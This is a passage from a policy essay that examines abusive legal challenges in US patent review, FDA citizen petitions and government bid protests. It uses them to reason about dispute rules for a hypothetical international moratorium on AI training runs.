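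If Vidal had thrown out the petition, VLSI would have kept a patent that might be invalid, and other chip makers would have had to respect it or challenge it themselves. She instead barred OpenSky from an active role and temporarily put Intel in charge of the case, as IPWatchdog's *Vidal Bans OpenSky from Active Role in VLSI IPR* (2022) reported. The case could continue despite OpenSky's misconduct only if the petition's merits were compelling, a higher standard than a reasonable likelihood of success, and she had the board check whether they were. Less than two weeks later, Vidal (2022) began her own review of the board's answer in *Order Issuing Sua Sponte Director Review of Compelling Merits Decision*.

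Vidal removed OpenSky from the case. She later reinstated it and made it pay reasonable fees as a sanction, as set out in *Order Restoring OpenSky as a Party*. In May 2023 the board ruled that all the challenged claims were unpatentable, so OpenSky had been right about the patent even though its motive was abusive.

The cancellation takes effect only after any appeals, and both VLSI and OpenSky appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases. OpenSky's lawyer was still correcting the company's brief, *Principal and Response Brief of Cross-Appellant OpenSky Industries, LLC* (Boundy, 2025), in May 2026. The same court had overturned the $675 million award in December 2023, for the separate reason that Intel had not infringed the patent.

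A second new company, Patent Quality Assurance, had challenged the $1.5 billion patent. In December 2022, Vidal found that it had also tried to extract payment from VLSI and had falsely claimed an exclusive arrangement with a witness, according to USPTO's *Director Vidal issues decisions on Director review in two cases*. She dismissed the company from the case it had brought.

The fee award was probably a weaker deterrent than OpenSky's loss of control over the case. If VLSI's lawyers had cost $1 million, a company with a 1 per cent chance of collecting $170 million could still have expected a profit. But a patent owner has no reason to pay a petitioner to withdraw if the review will continue anyway, and US law allows the board to finish a review after every petitioner has settled. Settlements are still common. Excluding those denied a review, 417 petitions ended in the half-year to March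 2026, 111 of them in settlement, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026).

A moratorium's reviewers could copy this remedy. If Norland filed a well-founded challenge and then offered to withdraw it for a trade licence, the reviewers could ask the treaty's staff or another state to present the evidence instead. Estria would then have no reason to grant the licence, because the reviewers would see the evidence of a dangerous run anyway. But the remedy works only against a filer that wants a payment or a concession. Norland would still get its three months of delay if the stay continued while someone else argued the case.

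Vidal's solution also depended on Intel being there to take over. That is less likely today. *USPTO Hour*, a presentation by the board's senior judges (Deshpande, Ankenbrand and colleagues, 2026), reports that under a binding 2025 decision, the office will normally refuse to let a party join a review if it has missed the one-year limit. There is good reason for this, because otherwise a defendant that had missed the limit could pay a front company to file a petition and then join it.

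### A hedge fund that wanted to win

The board had already considered a profit-seeking petitioner in 2015. Kyle Bass, an American hedge fund manager, was behind the Coalition for Affordable Drugs, which petitioned against a series of drug patents. One target, the drug maker Celgene, asked the board for sanctions, complaining that the petitions were meant to push down the share prices of companies Bass's fund had bet against.

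The board refused in September 2015, in *Coalition for Affordable Drugs v Celgene*. It reasoned that nearly everyone who obtains or challenges a patent hopes to make money, and that Congress had not limited petitions to competitors. It later found almost all the Celgene claims under review unpatentable, and the Federal Circuit upheld those rulings in 2019.

The two cases are more consistent than they first appear. According to IP Update, OpenSky's abuse was filing solely to extract a settlement, with no intention of seeing the review through. OpenSky was willing to lose on purpose. Bass's fund also wanted to profit, but it was prepared to argue its challenge to the end, and a win would have benefited drug buyers as well as the fund.

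Vidal was warier, however, of petitioners that make no products and that nobody has sued. She wrote that "legitimate questions may exist" about the purpose of such a petitioner, according to IPWatchdog. A short seller can also profit from the news of a petition before anyone rules on it, just as an American steelmaker can profit while an anti-dumping case is open. The Celgene ruling therefore allows some petitions whose filers care mainly about the disruption.

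This distinction is useful for a moratorium because it depends on conduct, not on how pleased Norland's officials were that Estria's chips were idle. Reviewers can check whether Norland supported its accusation with evidence, answered questions about it, and refrained from offering to drop it for an unrelated favour. Estria would know about any such offer and could report it, although diplomats can make an offer vague enough to deny.

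### The Director's power to refuse

The American statute bars the Director from starting a review in some cases but never requires the Director to start one. The patent office can therefore refuse a petition that meets the "reasonable likelihood" test. It used this power to refuse Intel's petitions, and in 2022 it adopted guidance that limited such refusals. Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart withdrew the guidance in February 2025, according to RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*.

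A month later Stewart added a first stage at which the Director decides whether to refuse a petition before anyone examines its merits. The new grounds for refusal included the "settled expectations" of an owner whose patent has been in force for several years. In October 2025 her successor, John Squires, also took over the decision on the merits, which panels of judges had made until then. USPTO's *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings* allowed him to refer complex questions to the judges, but he announced most decisions in short notices without explanation.

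Some of the factors have little to do with whether a patent is valid. Since March 2026 Squires has considered whether the products in dispute are made in the United States, and whether the petitioner is a small business that the patent owner has sued. In May 2026 he let seven Tesla petitions go forward. The reasons he gave in June included earlier inventions that the patent examiner had overlooked, the lack of a trial date and Tesla's American factories, according to National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise*.

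The effect on reviews was large. The table combines figures from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) and Legal 500's *IPR By The Numbers* (2026). It covers inter partes and post-grant reviews, and fiscal years end in September.

| Fiscal year | Reviews started | Petitions refused | Share started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
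| 2025 | about 620 | about 620 | 50% |
| 2026 | 379 | 552 | 41% |

New petitions fell from 1,433 in fiscal 2025 to 500 in fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2026 the Director refused 438 of the 782 petitions he considered at the first stage, or 56 per cent. Of the petitions that reached the second stage, 77 per cent led to a review, so weak evidence does not explain the lower success rate.

Squires and Duffy (2026) report in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* that first-stage refusals have since fallen from about 60 per cent of petitions in June 2025 to 15 per cent in September 2026. They say that petitioners have adapted to the new framework. Companies with little chance of passing the first stage presumably adapted by no longer filing, so the lower refusal rate does not show that access has recovered.

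Even a petitioner that passes the first stage cannot rely on the result. Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, counted 24 reviews that Squires first allowed and later decided he should have refused on discretionary grounds.

Under the statute, nobody can appeal the Director's decision on whether to start a review, and the courts have mostly not intervened. On 6 November 2025 the Federal Circuit upheld the office's refusals in *In re Motorola Solutions* and related cases. Google, Intel and other companies then tried new arguments, including a challenge to the settled expectations factor, according to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025). In February 2026 the National Law Review's *USPTO Director IPR Institution Discretion Survives APA Challenge* (2026) reported that the Federal Circuit had held that earlier instructions on refusing petitions were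 statements of policy, so the office did not have to consult the public before issuing them.

### Petitioners with a government behind them

The USPTO has also become much stricter about naming the real parties in interest, whereas Europe lets a front person file for a hidden client. In October 2025 it gave binding force to an older ruling that the board cannot consider a petition that doesn't name every real party. If the patent owner produces enough evidence to cast doubt on the list, the petitioner must prove it is complete.

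A petitioner that corrects its list can continue with a new filing date if the one-year limit has not passed. Otherwise, the omission can end the case at any stage. Deshpande and colleagues report that Squires ended seven TikTok reviews for this reason in March 2026. A month earlier, he had ended another company's review after the board issued its final decision.

Foreign governments cannot petition for these reviews. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that an American government agency is not a "person" entitled to ask for them. In March 2026 Squires applied the same reasoning to foreign states in a case that Tianma, a Chinese screen maker, had brought against LG Display. Tianma lost because it failed to prove that no foreign government was a real party or could control one. In January he had refused petitions by the Chinese chip maker Yangtze Memory against its American rival Micron because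 Yangtze had not made its ownership clear.

This rule prevents a rival government from attacking American patents through a company it controls. But a company with state shareholders may have the same commercial reasons to challenge a patent as any other defendant, and the patent may be invalid. The company can still argue that in court, but doing so is more expensive.

A moratorium could not bar governments from filing challenges, since only states would file them, but it could adopt the shifting burden of proof. If Estria produced evidence that Norland had arranged Sudmark's challenge, Sudmark would have to disclose its dealings with Norland or lose the case. This would make it harder for states to bring challenges through others. However, it is difficult for a state to prove that nobody asked it to file, and Estria might raise the same suspicion about every small state that challenged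 it.

### Seven challenges to one patent

Squires's supporters argue that reviews had become a way to wear patent owners down. A company could challenge the same patent several times, or wait for another company's petition to fail and then file a variation of it. According to Mondaq's *Stakeholders Spar Over USPTO Proposal To Limit AIA Reviews*, the office argues that even a sound patent becomes unreliable when challengers keep attacking it. Inventor's Digest's *A New Era For Patent Review* adds that individual inventors had often faced repeated reviews of the same claims.

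Repeated reviews make a valid patent more likely to be lost by mistake. If it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly losing each review, and the reviews are independent, it has a 52 per cent chance of losing at least one of seven. Real reviews are less independent because later petitions tend to repeat earlier arguments, but each extra attempt still adds some risk and legal cost. In June 2025 the patent office ended a review of a patent whose claims had faced seven earlier challenges.

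The same case also shows the difficulty, because the owner had endured repeated challenges, but the panel in one of the other reviews had found the same claims unpatentable. That decision was under appeal.

A limit on repeat petitions addresses this kind of harassment directly. The board now starts at most one review when a petitioner files several petitions against the same patent at once, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Refusing a first petition because the patent is old can block a legitimate challenge, since age does not make an invention less obvious and a company may learn about the patent only when the owner sues in the patent's eighth year.

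In the filing condition, refusals like these reduce every challenger's chance of a hearing. Suppose a moratorium's reviewers turned away 56 per cent of challenges before any stay, without looking at the evidence. Norland's expected gain would fall from 35 to 15.4 and Sudmark's from 25 to 11. Each would still expect to lose 21 from filing and retaliation alone, so neither would file, and the treaty would deter an honest challenger along with its worst one.

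### What the refused petitions might have found

The opponents' best evidence is the high rate at which the board cancels the patent claims it does review. It cancelled 93 per cent of the claims it decided in August and September 2026, compared with a long-run average of about 74 per cent, according to Finnegan's *IPR And PGR Statistics For Final Written Decisions* (2026). Reviews usually take about a year, so most of these probably began when the office was starting the fewest reviews. The patent lawyer Matt Johnson puts the share of petitions that led to a review at 24, 20 and 27 per cent in July, August and September 2025. The tighter filter may have admitted mainly the strongest cases, although 39 decisions over two months is a small sample.

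A rough calculation suggests that about 270 of the 438 petitions that Squires refused at the first stage in fiscal 2026 would have led to the cancellation of at least some patent claims. This assumes that the refused petitions were as strong as those he let through, in which case about 337 would have led to a review, and that every review would have reached a final decision. About 80 per cent of final decisions in the first half of that year cancelled at least some of the claims at issue. The estimate is probably too high, because some cases would have settled and the refused petitions may have been weaker. Several petitions can also concern one patent. But even half that number would mean that many invalid claims remained in force.

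The new policy does not protect all owners equally. In the first quarter of 2026, the office started reviews on 24.6 per cent of petitions against owners that make no products and 40.5 per cent of those against operating companies, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). Unified Patents challenges patents, so it has an interest in easier access to reviews. The difference may arise simply because owners without products assert older patents, which the settled expectations factor protects. Some of these owners are independent inventors, whom the policy is supposed to help, while others buy patents in order to sue.

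Companies have partly replaced petitions for inter partes review with requests for ex parte reexamination, in which an examiner reviews a patent again with little further involvement from the challenger. Challengers can file these requests anonymously and, if they fail, can still raise the same arguments in court. Requests reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, at 331 according to the National Law Review and 336 according to Legal 500, while petitions for inter partes review fell to 57. The restrictions therefore diverted some challenges into a procedure with fewer safeguards against anonymous filers.

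The office responded in April 2026 by letting owners submit up to 30 pages of objections before an examiner decides whether to reopen a patent. It has also proposed rules that would affect anonymous requests, according to Baker Botts.

Patent owners also filed more suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* reports that lawyers consider the new policies a likely cause. Many of the changes came late in that year, so they are unlikely to explain the whole increase. But an owner with a doubtful patent has more reason to sue when the defendant must challenge it in court, which costs more and takes longer than a Patent Office review.

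### One failed challenge that blocks the rest

The office wants to put some of these limits into a permanent rule. Its October 2025 proposal would require petitioners to give up any argument in other proceedings that the invention was old or obvious. It would also bar reviews when another tribunal is likely to rule on the patent first, or when an earlier proceeding has already upheld the same claims. The office received almost 11,500 comments. The rule went to the White House for review in July 2026, and officials there had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents by early October, according to *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* (Davis, 2026). Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 18 November.

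Under the proposal, one failed challenge would protect the claims from further review, no matter who requested it. Newly discovered evidence would not be an exception, according to Finnegan's *Recent USPTO Announcements* (2025). An owner would therefore have a reason to arrange a weak challenge to its own patent and defeat it. To address this, the proposal would allow another review if the first challenge was in bad faith, and the office could make an abusive petitioner pay the owner's legal fees.

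The same danger would arise in a moratorium. If a failed challenge permanently protected a training run, Estria could ask an ally to file a weak challenge and lose on purpose. If Sudmark later brought real evidence, it would first have to prove that the ally had filed in bad faith. A better rule would bar a second challenge only if it rested on the same facts.

In November 2026 Squires returned the decision on a petition's merits to panels of judges but kept the first-stage refusals for himself. The judges who decide to start a review will no longer conduct the trial. He also gave the judges guidelines that favour patent owners. According to Mayer Brown's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions To The PTAB* (2026), a petitioner must now make its case against a "substantial majority" of the claims it challenges, and the owner prevails on a claim if the evidence is evenly balanced.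 A company that challenges 20 claims and has an excellent case against only eight would meet the statutory test of one claim, but the judges would probably refuse the review.

The panels must also refuse a review if the owner offers a reasonable argument, backed by credible evidence, that the petitioner has not met this standard. That would be a dangerous test for deciding whether to review a training run, because Estria holds most of the facts and could nearly always produce a reasonable defence. It would make more sense as a test for the stay. Reviewers could examine Sudmark's evidence while training continued, and stop the run only if Estria's answer failed to persuade them.

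## Drug company petitions against generic rivals

When a medicine is about to lose its legal protection, its maker can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to approve a competitor's cheaper copy, arguing that the copy may be unsafe. The maker keeps its higher sales for as long as the objection delays approval, even if the FDA eventually rejects it. Norland's challenge to Estria's drug-design run works in much the same way, since a competitor raises a safety concern about a permission and benefits from the time spent resolving that concern.

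In 2007 Congress limited when the FDA could delay a generic drug because of a petition, and let the agency dismiss petitions filed mainly to cause delay. The FDA has reported few delays since then, but it has almost never found that a company acted in bad faith.

### What a day of delay is worth

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the brand-name original. The first generic usually costs 5 to 25 per cent less than the original. A second brings the price down to about half the original's, and six or more bring it down to a quarter. The brand loses 45 to 90 per cent of its market share within a year.

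Any interested person can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action. The FDA created the procedure in the 1970s to give ordinary citizens a part in its decisions, according to Feldman, Frondorf and Cordova in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Wander (2012) found that brand-name companies filed 68 per cent of the petitions they studied from 2001 to 2010, and that more than three-quarters of those targeted generics. The FDA denied 81 per cent of all the petitions in the study.

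Carrier and Wander estimate that one petition delayed a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million, or about $4.5 million a day. Another delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien by 1,225 days, at a cost of $3.1 billion. Both delays came before the 2007 reform.

### The 2007 reform

The reform added section 505(q) to the main US drug law. The section covers petitions that ask the FDA to act on a pending application for a generic or certain similar products. The petitioner must sign a certification that it did not hold the petition back and that it has included the unfavourable information it knows of. The certification must also name anyone paying for the filing.

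The FDA must answer a petition within 150 days (180 before 2012). It cannot extend this deadline for any reason, even if the petitioner consents. It also may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless it determines that the delay is necessary to protect public health. If it delays approval, it has 30 days to tell the generic's maker why and what further data would help.

The FDA has 150 days to answer a petition, but that limit does not apply to how long it can withhold approval once it finds a danger. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the agency declined to set an expected length for such delays because it could not predict how long a scientific question would take to resolve.

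A company can also restart the FDA's deadline to respond by filing a new petition. Purdue petitioned against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin in July 2012, filed another petition on the same subject in August, and withdrew the original in October. The FDA denied the August petition 191 days after the July filing, and Purdue then asked the agency to reconsider.

Section 505(q) lets the FDA deny a petition at any point if its primary purpose is delay and it does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue.

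*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) discusses three ways to curb petitions meant to delay generics: banning them, using procedure to prevent harm from them, or punishing the companies that file them. Congress relied mainly on procedure. In the filing condition, its rule against delay lowers s, the chance of a stay, and the deadline should lower D, the length of a stay.

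### Long petitions that arrive late

A follow-up study, Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016), covers all 124 petitions filed under section 505(q) from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 per cent of them. The FDA had issued 109 decisions on the substance of the petitions, and Carrier and Minniti count 100 of these as denials.

That count depends on how they treated 23 mixed decisions, in which the FDA granted one request and denied another. They classed 17 of these as denials because the company had won nothing important. For example, the FDA refused to require more tests of generic versions of the eye drug Restasis, but agreed to disclose which laboratory methods it would accept. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* counts mixed decisions separately.

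| Outcome, fiscal years 2008 to 2023 | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 189 | 71% |
| Partly granted | 58 | 22% |
| Granted | 10 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 3% |

The FDA's total includes requests it denied without commenting on their substance, so a denial does not always mean that the petitioner was wrong. Such denials let the agency meet its deadline while its scientists are still studying the generic. RAPS (2018) reported that Allergan, which makes Restasis and had three petitions denied, complained that these replies leave it unclear whether the FDA has decided anything. Allergan also said that they prompt companies to file new petitions, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2018).

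The timing of petitions is more suspicious. Of the 129 brand-name products that petitions protected, 50 had a petition filed within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection. Bayer filed one a day before a patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. The FDA denied 49 of these 50 petitions.

Delay is worth most near an expiry date, but an honest company might also file then, because a generic is usually close to approval. Some petitions would also fall near an expiry date by chance, since a drug can have several. Carrier and Minniti's evidence is therefore consistent with widespread filing for delay, but it cannot show how many companies filed for that reason.

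Petitions also grew longer, from an average of 14 pages in 2011 to 32 in 2015. The FDA granted only one of the 31 longer-than-average petitions that it decided. Carrier and Minniti suspect that companies add pages to slow the FDA down. If the petitions were longer because they raised serious scientific objections that took more pages to explain, they should have succeeded more often.

### The delays on record, and the ones that may be missing

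The FDA must report to Congress each year on how many approvals these petitions delayed. According to Carrier and Minniti's summary of the reports, six petitions delayed eight generics by 9 to 138 days from fiscal year 2008 to 2015. The FDA resolved 167 petitions in those years, so about one in 28 caused a recorded delay. The longest of these delays was about a ninth as long as the Ambien delay.

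A correction in the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* confirms that petitions caused one delay of 28 days in fiscal 2016 and none in 2017. Petitions delayed none of the 2,363 applications that the FDA approved from fiscal 2021 to 2023, according to the agency's *Fourteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* and the next two reports.

Carrier and Minniti think the FDA defines delay too narrowly. They found that it approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them, and 17 more within a month of a denial. The FDA may have held these drugs back until it had dealt with the petitions. They point out that a company can challenge a denial in court, so officials have a reason to announce the denial and the approval together, when the generic is about to reach the market anyway.

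But the dates would look the same if the FDA finished reviewing a generic on its normal schedule and then hurried to answer the petition. Ten of the 23 approvals also came on a single day, for versions of the antipsychotic Seroquel. To find a hidden delay, an outsider would have to know when the FDA would have approved the drug without the petition.

Even a small chance of delay can make a petition worth filing. Suppose a petition has a 4 per cent chance of delaying a generic by 60 days, and each day of delay is worth $1 million to the brand-name company. The company's expected gain is $2.4 million, probably several times what it pays its lawyers and scientists for the petition. This may be why petitions did not decline in the first years after the reform. Carrier and Wander found that filings rose from 27 a year before it to 34 a year after, although they had only about three years of post-reform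 data.

### The one finding of bad faith

By 2016 the FDA had never used its power to dismiss a petition as a delaying tactic, according to Carrier and Minniti. The wording of the law gives officials little reason to use it. They must find both that the petition's primary purpose is delay and that it raises no valid issue. A petition that raises no valid issue will fail on the science alone, so the generic's maker doesn't need a ruling on motive, and such a ruling would give the company that filed the petition another finding to dispute in court. The FDA also employs scientists to judge drugs and has less experience investigating companies' motives.

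In October 2018 the FDA published draft guidance on these petitions, and it finalized the guidance in September 2019. The guidance lists factors for judging a petition's purpose. If the FDA finds that the purpose was delay, it may say so in its reply to the petition. It also intends to refer the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, and to highlight the finding in its annual report to Congress.

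The guidance also narrows the set of petitions that receive special treatment. If a generic would not be ready for approval within 150 days anyway, the FDA does not treat the petition as a possible cause of delay, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. PhRMA, the trade association for brand-name drug makers, had objected that the draft conflicted with section 505(q) and made it harder for companies to go to court.

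The first finding of bad faith came in December 2021, against Par Sterile Products. Par sells Vasostrict, an injection that raises dangerously low blood pressure, and had sued Eagle Pharmaceuticals for patent infringement over a generic version. The court rejected the argument that the pH of Eagle's product would drift upwards, and ruled that the product did not infringe. Par then petitioned the FDA on 8 November, claiming that the pH would rise in storage and might make the drug less stable.

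The FDA replied after 37 days. It wrote that Par had offered no evidence of the drift, left out data that contradicted its claim and not addressed the court's findings. It concluded that the petition seemed intended mainly to delay Eagle's drug. It approved the drug the same day and referred Par to the FTC. Kurt Karst, a food and drug lawyer, said in Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition* that he had never seen such a reply.

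Even this may not have been a formal use of the dismissal power, because the letter said only that the FDA "would have grounds" to deny the petition for that reason. Par denied wanting to cause delay. Its lawyer said that the court had never seen data on batches released at the upper end of Eagle's pH range, and that Par had raised the issue privately in September.

The FDA could judge Par's purpose without reading its internal emails because a court had just examined the same claim. Reviewers of AI training runs would rarely have such a record, unless a state repeated an accusation they had already rejected.

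FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists the Par petition as the only one in fiscal 2022 that the agency judged to be mainly for delay. The agency made no such finding in 2023, and by July 2026 it had not listed a report for any later year.

### The sham test and ViroPharma's 43 filings

Petitions to the FDA have the same antitrust immunity as anti-dumping petitions, and lose it if they are shams. The Supreme Court defined a sham in *Professional Real Estate Investors v Columbia Pictures* (1993). Film studios had sued a hotel owner for copyright infringement because it rented films to its guests, and they had lost. The owner argued that the lawsuit was a sham, meant only to damage its business.

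The Court ruled that a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win. A court considers the litigant's motive only if the suit is baseless, and then asks whether the litigant was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself rather than through its result. The studios had a reasonable argument, so they kept their immunity.

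A rule like this would protect Sudmark's reasonable challenges without a search of its files, but it would protect Norland equally well if Norland could find one respectable expert to support its claim.

The test is hard to meet even when the timing looks suspicious. In *Apotex v Acorda* (2016), a generic maker argued that its rival's petition must have been a sham because the FDA denied the petition on the same day it approved the generic. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that the FDA's guidance on petitions weakened that inference.

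In 2021, Pink Sheet could find only one case that the FTC had brought over abusive citizen petitions. In 2017, the FTC sued Shire ViroPharma, which made the antibiotic Vancocin, for trying to delay generic versions. The FTC alleged that the company had made 43 filings at the FDA and sued the agency three times, all without merit. By Pink Sheet's count, 24 of the filings were citizen petitions.

The number of failed filings might have helped the FTC. When a company has made a long series of filings, several federal appeals courts ask whether it filed as a matter of policy, without regard to merit, which is easier to prove than that each filing was baseless. But no court decided whether ViroPharma's petitions were shams. A district court dismissed the case in March 2018 because the filings had stopped almost five years before the FTC sued, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld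 the dismissal in February 2019. The law the FTC had relied on lets it sue in federal court only when a company is breaking the law or about to do so. For past conduct, the FTC would have had to use its own administrative procedure.

A drug company that files petitions to delay a generic has no reason to continue once the generic is on sale, so a penalty that covers only current abuse will often come too late. Norland would likewise stop filing challenges once Estria's training run finished. A moratorium's penalty for abuse would therefore have to cover past challenges.

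### Petitions that were right

Some petitions have raised real safety questions. In May 2011 Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics asked the FDA not to approve new versions of the painkiller oxycodone unless they met limits on certain impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA had been trying to reduce these impurities since 2002. It agreed that makers should either meet the limits or provide studies showing that the impurities were not expected to cause cancer or mutations. It refused some of the companies' other requests.

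A petition can be correct even if it is filed when delay is most valuable. Only one of the 50 late petitions succeeded. It concerned a generic version of Suboxone, an opioid addiction treatment, and the FDA decided that the application should include data showing that impurities were minimal. A rule against filing in the last six months would have excluded it along with the other 49.

Brand-name companies have often studied a drug for a decade or more, so they may notice a problem that patients and doctors would miss. RAPS notes that petitions frequently raise important issues about generics, although few succeed, probably because the FDA usually knows about the problem already or disagrees that it is serious. The FDA also has the generic maker's test results, which the petitioner usually hasn't seen.

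### The deadline and the penalties compared

The deadline and the rule against delay seem to have achieved more than the penalties. Recorded delays became rare and fairly short from the first year of the reform, long before any official accused a company of bad faith. The rule also works regardless of the petitioner's motive, because the FDA only has to decide whether approving the generic now would be dangerous. The deadline and the rule took effect together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

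Penalties may have had some effect later. The FDA resolved an average of 21 petitions a year in fiscal 2008 to 2018, but only about seven a year in 2019 to 2023. The draft guidance came out at the start of the fiscal year in which the decline began. The FDA says the guidance may have contributed, but it isn't sure the decline will last. Companies may have feared public criticism and an FTC investigation, or the FDA may have counted fewer petitions because it narrowed its definition of those covered by section 505(q). The threat of punishment was modest, since the reports for 2021 to 2023 contain only one finding of bad faith and the FTC had lost in court.

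A similar rule in a moratorium would let a training run continue during a challenge unless the reviewers found that stopping it was necessary for safety. If they stopped Estria's run in only one of every 25 challenges, Norland's expected gain from delay would fall from 30 to 1.2. Its slim chance of winning would add 5, for a total of 6.2, far less than its costs of 25.75, so Norland would not file. Drug companies kept filing partly because they had little to fear from retaliation or penalties. If Norland faced only the filing cost of 1, it would keep filing too, though its challenges would rarely do Estria much harm.

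The reviewers would need to work faster than the FDA, which has about five months to answer a petition. Estria's run also takes five months, so under the same deadline a ruling might come only when the model was finished, too late to undo the training. The reviewers would have to decide within days whether Sudmark's evidence justified a stay, but could take longer over the final ruling.

Short deadlines also take staff away from other work. The FDA has mostly met its 150-day limit, but partly by moving people from other tasks, including citizen petitions that may raise more important safety concerns. Ned Sharpless, its acting commissioner in 2019, said that petitions had rarely delayed approvals but did burden the review process, according to the Center for Biosimilars. In a moratorium, Norland might file several challenges with no hope of stopping a run, just to keep reviewers too busy to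 approve Estria's next run. Having separate staff handle challenges and exemption requests would make that harder.

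## Protests against US government contracts and the loser-pays trial

A deadline and a rule against delay seem to have restrained drug companies' petitions more than penalties did. US government contracting also has a deadline, but a protest can trigger an automatic stay, so a supplier that loses a contract can often keep the work for a few more months by protesting. Congress has tried since 2017 to make some losing protesters pay. Its first attempt collected no money, and its second limits the penalty to 5 per cent of what the supplier is paid during the protest and applies only if the protest had no reasonable basis.

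### How a protest stops a contract

In a bid protest, a company complains that a government agency broke the rules when it asked for bids or awarded a contract. The company can file the protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, not the agencies it reviews. If GAO finds that the agency broke the rules and that this harmed the company, it sustains the protest and recommends a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again.

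A protest filed early enough normally stops the agency from awarding the contract, or the winner from working on it, until GAO rules. The agency can override this stay if it finds in writing that the need is urgent. Once it has awarded the contract, it can also override the stay by finding in writing that going ahead is in the country's best interests. By law, GAO must decide nearly every protest within 100 days. GAO reported meeting this limit in every case in fiscal 2026, after extending its deadlines to allow for a 43-day government shutdown.

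Most protests end much sooner. In a letter to Congress, GAO (2025) counted 5,797 protests over ten years that it developed in full, which took 78 days on average, and 10,945 that ended earlier, after an average of 23 days. Norland needs about 2.1 months (64 days) of delay to profit from a challenge, so a 78-day stay would be worth its trouble but a 23-day stay would not.

A recent case shows what a protester can lose without a stay. The Air Force asked for satellite terminals that already had a military certification, but chose a $180 million bid from iGov, which would have to modify its terminal and get it certified again. ATP, which had bid $300 million, protested too late to trigger the stay, so iGov kept working. GAO ruled for ATP in December 2024. According to GAO's annual report for fiscal 2025 (GAO, 2025), the Air Force did not dispute the ruling but refused to reopen the award because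 changing supplier would by then have cost too much and taken too long. ATP therefore won its protest without getting the contract, much as Sudmark could prove its accusation after Estria's model was finished.

### What a losing supplier gains from the stay

If the company already doing the work, known as the incumbent, bids for the next contract and loses, its protest keeps the successor out. The agency still needs the work done, so it may extend the old contract or give the incumbent a temporary one, known as a bridge contract.

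Suppose an incumbent receives $10 million every 30 days and keeps 10 per cent as profit. A protest that lasts 78 days earns it about $2.6 million in profit, even if GAO rejects every argument. The filing fee is $500, so only very large legal bills would use up that profit.

A losing bidder that doesn't hold the old contract earns nothing during the stay and gains only if GAO or the agency reopens the competition. It therefore resembles Sudmark, while the incumbent resembles Norland.

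Nobody seems to know how often incumbents protest for this reason. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a feeling in the market that they do, "whether true or not". Fox Rothschild's *Congressional Bid Protest Concerns Lack Evidence* argues that Congress should stop trying to limit protests until somebody produces data showing a problem.

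### Few protests, and half of them get something

Protests are rare. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found in 2018 that companies had protested less than 0.3 per cent of defence contracts between fiscal 2008 and 2016, and had filed about three protests for every billion dollars spent. GAO later put the share at about 1.6 per cent for fiscal 2020 to 2024, when companies protested 2,301 of 143,503 defence procurements. GAO's count left out orders placed under existing contracts, so the two figures may not be comparable.

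Companies protest a larger share of procurements when more money is at stake. They protested 2.1 per cent of those worth $5 million to $10 million and 7.4 per cent of those worth more than $1 billion.

GAO's figures for all agencies come from its own reports and, for fiscal 2026, from Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Protester got some relief |
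|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 (15%) | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 (13%) | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 (31%) | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 (16%) | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 (14%) | 52% |
| 2026 | 1,587 | 412 | 43 (10%) | about 50% |

The last column includes cases in which the agency voluntarily changed course before GAO ruled. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), an opinion article in Washington Technology, argues that fewer filings and steady relief are evidence against a flood of frivolous protests.

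That is probably right, but the 50 per cent overstates how many protests are sound. Agencies do not have to explain why they give in, and some may do so because reopening a competition is less trouble than defending it, even if the protest is unsound. GAO sustained only 53 of the 1,737 cases it closed in fiscal 2025, or 3 per cent, but that figure leaves out every protest in which the agency saw its mistake and corrected it early. The share of sound protests must therefore lie between 3 and 50 per cent, and we cannot narrow the range much further from these figures.

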